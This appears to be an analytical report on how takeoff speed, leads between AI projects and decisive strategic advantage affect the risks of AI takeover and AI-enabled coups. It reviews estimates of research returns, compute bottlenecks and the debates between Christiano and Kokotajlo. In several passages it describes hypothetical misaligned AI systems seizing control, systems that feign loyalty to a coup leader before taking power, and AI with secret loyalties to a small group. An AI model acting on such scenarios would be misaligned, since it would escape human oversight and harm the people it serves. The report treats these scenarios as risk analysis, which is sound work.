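# How takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage affect the risks of AI takeover and AI-enabled coup

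## AI takeover, AI-enabled coup and the terms needed to compare them

Advanced AI could leave AI systems, or a few people who command them, in control of a country or the world. For example, a company might automate its own research and within a year run systems far more capable than those of any rival or government. Millions of copies would work at once, outdoing the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Power could then be seized in two ways, which can follow the same course until the last step. The systems may be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and may use their place in the company's research, and later in the army and the economy, to shut people out of power permanently. Or the systems may do exactly what the chief executive tells them, and the chief executive may use them to take power.

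If the systems end up in charge, the outcome is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of a country or the world against the will of the people their developers meant them to serve. If the chief executive ends up in charge, the outcome is an AI-enabled coup ("coup" for short), in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and says that established democracies are also at risk.

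It is also possible that nobody seizes control. Rivals may catch up with the company, a government may bring it under effective oversight, or the people and AI systems in the lead may not use their power to seize it. A war or an engineered pandemic could still occur.

The same sequence of events can include both an AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover. A coup leader may rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and, as Forethought points out, the coup may then succeed for a while until the systems take power for themselves. Anyone who adds up the two probabilities has to decide where to count such a case. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the danger from power-seeking humans probably arrives earlier than the danger of AI takeover, because AI systems can seize control more easily when helping willing people who already hold substantial power.

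Domination by a state is also hard to classify. A state with a large enough advantage in AI could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", in the words of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). If the state's courts and elections still work, it dominates other countries without a coup at home. If a small group has already captured the state, the same advantage could let that group extend its coup to the rest of the world.

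### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The best-known scale, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. On this scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

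Bostrom's middle category, the "moderate" takeoff, is wide and covers much of what alarms researchers today. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which AI systems do all AI research and nothing else holds progress back. On the paper's central figures, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half. A takeoff on that timescale would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

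In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

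The two scales can give opposite results for the same takeoff. Suppose weaker AI has already doubled the economy in four years, and a laboratory then goes from human-level to vastly superhuman systems in three days. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but fast by Bostrom's, so a claim that takeoff will be "slow" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the scale.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, the acceleration comes from AI improving AI software, without more or better chips. This version attracts the most attention because a company can put an improved system to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. Once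 AI research is fully automated, progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, written *r*, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1.

### Leads, gaps and decisive advantage

A lead is the calendar time by which one project is ahead of the next. A capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than its rivals' at a given moment. If a rival is six months behind on the same path, the gap is the progress the leader has made in the last six months. At today's pace, that is half a year of progress. If progress were ten times faster, the same six-month lead would produce a gap equal to five years of progress at today's pace.

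Diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities from the leader to rivals and the wider economy, can close the gap again. Spread to rivals affects power most directly, and Chan and colleagues count diffusion among the things that could preserve checks on it. Spread to the wider economy lets outsiders see what the systems can do. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues treat takeoff and diffusion as separate disagreements. Capabilities could rise very quickly inside a laboratory while the economy hardly changes, and governments would then see little of the gains until the laboratory deployed the systems.

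Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether an actor has one depends on everyone else's strength as much as on its own. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to levels of AI capability. Very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country that has only today's systems, but not over a competitor one level behind. Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to achieve, because the leader would have to undermine a nuclear rival's ability to threaten retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets this condition for any decisive military advantage.

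Seizing one country can take much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So a decisive strategic advantage would be enough for a coup or a takeover, but neither always requires one.

A world is multipolar if several actors have comparable AI and none can overpower the rest. By contrast, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can come to power by any means, so a world government founded by treaty would qualify. A multipolar world may also be temporary. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes how treaties might halt the contest before anyone gains a decisive advantage, and how a later shift in power might still produce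 a singleton.

People often run speed and the number of leaders together, as if "fast" meant "one winner" and "slow" meant "many". They are separate variables, and all four combinations are possible:

- Fast, with one leader: a single project automates its research first and leaves everyone else behind.
- Fast, with several leaders: two or three projects automate their research within weeks of each other, or spies copy the leader's best system, and all of them race ahead together.
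- Slow, with one leader: a government merges its country's AI companies into one project and denies chips to foreign rivals, so that capabilities grow over many years but only one organisation has them.
- Slow, with several leaders: capabilities grow over many years and spread as they grow.

Takeoff speed affects how many projects share the lead, because the same lead in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. But slowing research does not necessarily keep several projects level with each other. A single national project could slow research while leaving no rival projects near its level.

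### From a runaway machine to a human coup

People were arguing about takeoff speed well before they worried about AI-enabled coups. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with various people improving various technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that one project's capabilities could rapidly outpace those of the rest of the world.

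Bostrom's book of 2014 put the case for a rapid takeoff into a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs the rest of the argument in order to refute it. In that reconstruction, a system that goes through an intelligence explosion will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whoever has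 that advantage determines the future.

Critics doubted that any project would reach the crossover soon. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, illustrates the difficulty with Google. Suppose the company makes web searches 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast, and a feedback loop that weak takes a very long time to matter. The example is less reassuring now than in 2014, because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, but it still shows that the share of its own inputs that a project produces is the quantity to watch.

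In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a commenter argued that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can overcome the major armies. Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

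By 2018 Christiano had argued for gradual takeoff on the grounds that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one. A somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an impact, so he expected weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest ones exist. No project would suddenly pull far ahead in an otherwise ordinary world. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception. The best counterargument he knew was that humans differ only modestly from chimpanzees yet far outcompete them. He thought the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers select their systems for usefulness at every stage. His argument also suggests that a single dominant leader is less likely, since rivals who already own nearly-as-good systems are hard to overpower. It does not rule one out, and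 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a soft takeoff could end in a decisive strategic advantage.

In most of these arguments the winner was an AI system, but Bostrom's definition also allows for people and governments, which he counted among the intelligent systems that compete for power. The idea of a race brought states into the discussion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the winner could use a decisive strategic advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by military force. Then, in 2025, Forethought turned to the people inside the leading company or state. It is concerned that AI removes the need for human supporters through AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties (hidden dispositions of AI systems to serve one person or group) and exclusive access (only a few people being able to use the most powerful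 systems). Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, now list the loss of control over AI and the erosion of checks on power as separate dangers of an intelligence explosion.

### The causal chain and the two questions

The argument that connects a sharp acceleration with a seizure of power has four links:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and progress speeds up.
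2. The faster pace widens the gap between the leader and everyone else.
3. The gap becomes large enough to defeat whoever would resist.
4. The AI systems, or the people who command them, use that power to seize control.

Any step in this chain can fail. Research may run short of computing power for experiments, or rivals may copy the leader's methods. An opponent may have a nuclear deterrent that better software cannot remove. The leader may also be well controlled and unwilling to seize power. A coup can also happen without this chain of events. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious when several companies have similar capabilities, because a head of state or an executive can abuse a position they already hold.

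An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup can develop through the same steps until the last one. At that step, a takeover requires misaligned systems that escape human control, while a coup requires people who want power and AI systems that will help them get it. Well-aligned systems might help if their developers had aligned them to one person.

A change in how AI is developed can affect the total risk that people or AI systems seize control, the way that risk is divided between coup and takeover, or both. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 6 per cent and the chance of a coup is 4 per cent, with no overlap, for a total of 10 per cent. If slower progress halved both, the total would fall to 5 per cent and takeover would still make up three-fifths of it. If developers instead trained their systems to obey the head of the project without question, the chance of a takeover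 might fall to 3 per cent while the chance of a coup rose to 7 per cent. The total would still be 10 per cent, but someone who looked only at takeover would think the risk had halved.

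## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

If AI systems could do everything that a leading laboratory's researchers do, the laboratory could run the equivalent of an enormous research staff on chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Models produce roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person one working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI's capacity would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

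A workforce of that size would speed up research immediately. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much effort goes into each improvement and how hard it is to make, which are the two factors in Bostrom's formula.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study innovation put both forces into one equation. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

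growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of software halves the rate at which the same staff can improve it.

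As long as people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. After full automation it grows in step with *A*, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour from the same chips. Replacing *L* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Every improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates, and lowers it if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort are the ratio *r* = λ/β, so the dividing line is *r* = 1. Researchers can also estimate *r* from history, because it is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

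Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ set to 1, and a first doubling that takes six months, the results are:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Doublings until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5 | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.0, 5.3, 4.8 | about 20 |
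| 1.9 | 0.72 | 6.0, 4.3, 3.1 | about 7 |

The equation implies that if *r* stays above 1, software becomes infinitely good by a fixed date. At *r* = 1.2 in this example, that would happen after about four and a half years. This is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. At some point *r* must fall below 1, but the equation does not show when.

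### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill compared software progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which means progress could fade.

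Chan and colleagues get their tenfold speed-up by averaging these results, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. A λ above 1 is unusual because it assumes that researchers become more productive as their numbers grow. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

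Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrive at a median *r* of 1.2 by a longer route. They begin with 1.4, an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI for image-recognition software, and then adjust it:

- They double it, because more efficient training makes systems more capable as well as cheaper.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.
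- They cut it to 3, because the computing power available for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They cut it to 1.7, because part of the past progress came from researchers picking easy gains on each new scale of hardware.
- They cut it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen as software nears its limits.

The final estimate of *r* is close to 1 and depends on large adjustments, so a modest change to one of them can reverse the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden base the doubling in the first step on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 throughout would lower the final estimate to about 1.0. Their range for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this uncertainty.

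They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run begins when a laboratory replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation holds computing power constant and draws four quantities:

- the immediate speed-up in software progress, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8
- the initial value of *r*, between 0.4 and 3.6
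- the distance to the limits of software, between 6 and 16 years of AI progress at recent rates
- the effect of extra parallel labour on the pace of research, an exponent between 0.15 and 0.6

In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. The same amounts of progress fit into four months in 41 and 12 per cent of runs. A "year of progress" includes the recent contributions of both extra chips and better software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so if only software improves, three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software gains. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to at most one significant figure.

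Most of the speed in a typical run of Davidson and Houlden's model comes from the initial jump at automation, whereas Chan and colleagues leave that jump out and get all of their speed from compounding. Compounding is weaker in Davidson and Houlden's model because the median value for extra parallel labour is only 0.3, which reflects their assumptions that researchers get in one another's way and that half the work of research depends on experiments. With that value and *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last, rather than 89 per cent. Progress would need about 66 doublings to become ten times faster than it was just after automation, but at the median distance to software's limits, only 44 remain. In their main simulation, the pace would leap as soon as the laboratory switched on its automated researchers, while in Chan and colleagues' example it would rise steadily.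 Real automation would probably be more gradual, but a variant in which the boost builds up over five years supports the same broad conclusions.

Both analyses treat better researchers and more researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He models two returns separately. Efficiency returns measure how quickly software lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do. Capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over the tasks that still need people. Progress accelerates only if both are above 1. Extra AI labour is little use while the remaining tasks are limited by how fast people work, and AI that can do more tasks has to spread the same chips across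 all of them.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them, and published estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The near-even odds therefore mostly reflect poor data on how fast efficiency is improving. They also leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely.

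### What could hold progress back

**Computing power for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, with experiments using the rest. If a laboratory's research staff grew a thousandfold and its stock of chips did not, the new staff might spend their time waiting for results.

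How much this would matter depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments, which economists express with a number, ρ (rho). At ρ = 0, which Davidson and Houlden assume, more thinking always speeds up research, though by less and less. Below 0, a fixed stock of chips limits the total speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson finds that at ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30, which would still allow an explosion by most people's standards. If labour and chips carry equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), so at ρ = −0.5 it drops to 4, which would allow little beyond the initial jump.

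Nobody has a good measurement of ρ. One argument for a value near zero is that the ratio of chips to researchers has changed enormously over the years and neither has become a hard limit. But this is weaker evidence if the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson and Houlden point out that laboratories can run no more of these than before, because the largest runs have grown along with the supply of chips.

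Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. This argument works if useful experiments stay the same size. If they must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better algorithms make both more efficient, but the shortage of computing power for experiments remains. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible.

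The evidence is mixed on whether experiments must grow. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs and fairly small gains in small ones, so a laboratory that tested only at small scale could have underrated it. That some gains depend on scale also casts doubt on the estimates of *r*, which come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips. Ho and Whitfill argue that running experiments is the quickest way to make progress on the question. For instance, a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest surveying research managers as a cheaper substitute.

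**Data.** Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method works well for AI research, where a computer can quickly check whether a change made training more efficient, but less well for biology, where checking may require a slow laboratory experiment.

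The difference could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while its broader abilities lag. A company with such AI might have a large advantage in research software but no comparable advantage in persuasion, strategy or manufacturing. The lag might not last, since a narrow system could discover a much better way of learning from few examples.

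**Tasks that resist automation.** If two parts of a process each account for half its cost, making one of them free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain why AI progress may come in spurts. AI could speed up the parts that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and progress would then stall on the parts that are hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. Some of the easy-to-check parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

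Tadepalli's high figure for capability returns is evidence that this obstacle is shrinking quickly enough. He derives it from measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. To convert task lengths into the share of all research that AI can do, he has to make an assumption about how common very long tasks are. If the remaining human work consists of judgement that no timed task captures, his figure is too high.

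**Long training runs.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, which could limit how quickly AI systems can develop better successors. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a variant of their model in which laboratories spend part of their software gains on shortening training, so that its length halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it. However, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely because of training time and limited computing power. They report that even aggressive assumptions give a takeoff of months.

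### How far automation had gone by late 2026

AI companies publish measures of how much of their own work they have automated. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, and it says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance.

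These figures show how much AI is used more clearly than how much it speeds up research. A company can automate coding and still wait just as long for experiments. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. AI's research judgement has improved more slowly than its coding. When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on decisions about what to do next, its Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

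In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available data to ask whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate with no additional people or chips. Three quantities multiply together, and the product must be more than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better software) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the effort going into it have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on an Epoch AI index, on which a tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort on their own, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. Even if Anthropic's fourfold estimate is right, the actual gain since early 2025 has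 been about 9 per cent per point, so seven points do not quite double research effort. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

That conclusion could change with better data. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, published by Ho in February 2026, has software efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop already passes. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold now that AI does so much of the coding, which would raise the threshold again. Both Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues lack the same evidence, because AI companies rarely publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient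 or how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

A loop that is too weak today could become strong enough as people do less of the work. After full automation, it is strong enough if *r* is above 1. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI system could build its successor without progress speeding up threefold.

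### Three feedback loops and who controls them

Improvements in hardware might keep AI progress accelerating if software alone cannot. In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues describe three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and methods that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories, mines and transport that chip-making needs. Davidson and colleagues expect laboratories to automate software research first, since it happens entirely on computers and laboratories have complete records of their work. They expect chip production to come last because it requires advanced robots.

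The odds in the table are their rough guesses at how likely progress is to accelerate once AI has taken over the work, ignoring regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Who controls the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train new models | 50% | 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
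| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and make new chips | 65% | 75% | Also chip designers, chip makers and their suppliers |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 90% | Also mining, construction and energy industries |

The odds improve down the table because physical production suffers less from diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve the design, output more than doubles. For chip technology, past data suggest that each doubling of research inputs, which include laboratory equipment as well as labour, produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, Davidson and Houlden in August 2025 put the chance that progress at least initially accelerates after automation at about 60 per cent, which is higher than the table's figure, but Tadepalli's estimate of 49 per cent is close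 to it.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by the feedback loops each one needs. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs both of these and the chip production loop. With each additional loop, the leading company needs more people to cooperate.

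Because a software explosion needs no new chips, suppliers and foreign governments would have little to withhold during the critical months. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI computing power is located. They think power could end up with a single country or even a single company if the explosion is large enough to put the front-runner very far ahead.

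An AI-technology explosion would give other countries influence over AI progress. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and firms in Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the process. Any of them could slow progress by refusing to share its knowledge or refit its factories. A full-stack explosion would depend on more of the economy, including energy and raw materials, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to distribute power most broadly. China and the Gulf states could play a large part because they can build industry quickly and regulate it lightly. Even if more countries share power, it can still be concentrated within each of them, and Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian states may have an advantage in a race to build industry.

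The order of events also matters. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for factories. Suppliers keep their bargaining power, and rivals have years to catch up. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting systems shorten the delays in designing and making chips. By the time the company needed its suppliers, it might be able to outbid, replace or coerce them. It would not have to own factories from the start. Cunningham and colleagues observe that individual AI companies already benefit from a loop in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips.

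## How a head start becomes a large or lasting gap

Faster progress makes the gap between a leader and a rival larger, but it does not make the gap last longer. If a rival follows the same research path three months behind the leader, the gap is three months of progress at today's pace. If progress is ten times faster, the same delay amounts to what would take 2.5 years at today's pace. In both cases, the rival will reach the leader's present position in three months, so the gap will close by then if the leader stops improving.

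A constant lead in time produces a growing gap for as long as progress accelerates. Suppose the rival follows the path of Chan and colleagues' software intelligence explosion three months behind the leader. At first, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. After 17 months, when the efficiency of the leader's software has doubled nine times, it is about 15 times as efficient as the rival's, so the leader could run about 15 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips. The rival reaches the leader's 17-month level of efficiency three months later.

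### Unequal chips, copying and theft

The lead stays at three months only if the rival can repeat everything the leader did at the same speed. A rival with fewer chips runs fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so it takes longer to complete each stage and the lead grows. The table applies several assumptions to the same 17-month path.

| Rival, starting three months late | When it reaches the leader's 17-month level |
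|---|---|
| Same number of chips | 3 months after the leader |
| Half the chips, research half as fast | 20 months after |
| Half the chips, research about a fifth slower | 7 months after |
| Half the chips, research half as fast, steals the leader's model in month 12 | 5 months after |

The difference between 20 months and 7 comes from how much extra research labour speeds up research, which is disputed. Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumption, halving the number of AI researchers slows research by only about a fifth. In every case, a rival with half the chips can run only half as many copies of its AI, even after its software has caught up.

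A rival can shorten the lead by copying the leader's methods. If it learns of each new method a month after the leader starts using it, and can apply it immediately, its software stays at most about a month behind. If progress is ten times faster than today, that month equals ten months of progress at today's pace. The rival may also have to train a new model before it benefits, which adds to the delay.

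A thief who steals a finished model skips the training and can run the model the same day, but the leader keeps improving. If the theft happens in month 12 of the example above, the leader's software doubles in efficiency again within seven weeks. A thief with as many chips as the leader could keep up by doing the same research with the same AI. A thief with half as many falls behind again. Because the theft let it start level with the leader, though, it ends up 5 months behind instead of 20.

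### Whether one project can hoard its way to dominance

If fast progress turns a short lead into a large gap, even a fairly smooth takeoff might leave one project far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, as he had heard Christiano describe it. He argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

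In his view, several times in the last 300 years the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, by 1860 iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. No nation actually conquered the world, because several great powers advanced together and none was 30 years ahead of the others. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes only 3 to 0.3 years, and leads of that length are common between technology projects.

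The historical claim is open to doubt, since a modern army sent back 30 years would soon run out of the fuel and spare parts that only a modern economy can supply. Kokotajlo says he is no historian. The claim that a single project could build such a lead drew more criticism. Critics said the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo replied that the leading project would only have to keep secrets. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries and keep some of its own secret. The project with the most secret discoveries therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Having more ideas speeds up its research, so its stock of secret discoveries grows faster than anyone else's.

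To turn a head start into a large or lasting gap, a project has to prevent leaks and survive without selling what it knows. Kokotajlo expected leaks to increase much less than the pace of research, because spies would still have to rise through human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project. He also noted that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

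He imagined leading companies that "go quiet" as research speeds up, with the front-runner's lead narrowing from a year to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. Six months at 10 to 100 times the pace would equal 5 to 50 years of progress, so the lead would reach his 30-year mark only at 60 times the pace or more.

**The objection from trade.** Christiano answered that hoarding is a bad strategy for a project that wants to grow. Companies routinely pay to use each other's private inventions. A project that refuses to sell its own has less money to buy other people's technology, and less to spend on chips and energy, which he considered more important to AI progress than the insights of a few brilliant people. The disadvantage is small while AI earns little, but once the technology is valuable enough to transform the economy,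 projects that sell it should grow much faster than those that keep it to themselves. A hoarder's investors would also fall behind, because its competitors' investors would be getting richer every year.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quantifies the trade objection, assuming that the whole world gets the same AI at the same time and that larger economies grow faster. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters trade freely with one another, they form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output at the start to win by refusing to trade. By design, the calculation excludes the case Kokotajlo had in mind, in which one country has better AI than the others.

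Kokotajlo thought a hoarder might need investors' patience for only a few years, and that a government could fund one indefinitely by taxing the booming economy around it. A company can also earn money by selling the use of its AI while keeping the model and methods secret. Leading AI companies already do this, which considerably weakens the trade objection.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small groups have often gained control of large ones, and that a company might take over its own government through lobbying and activism without fighting it.

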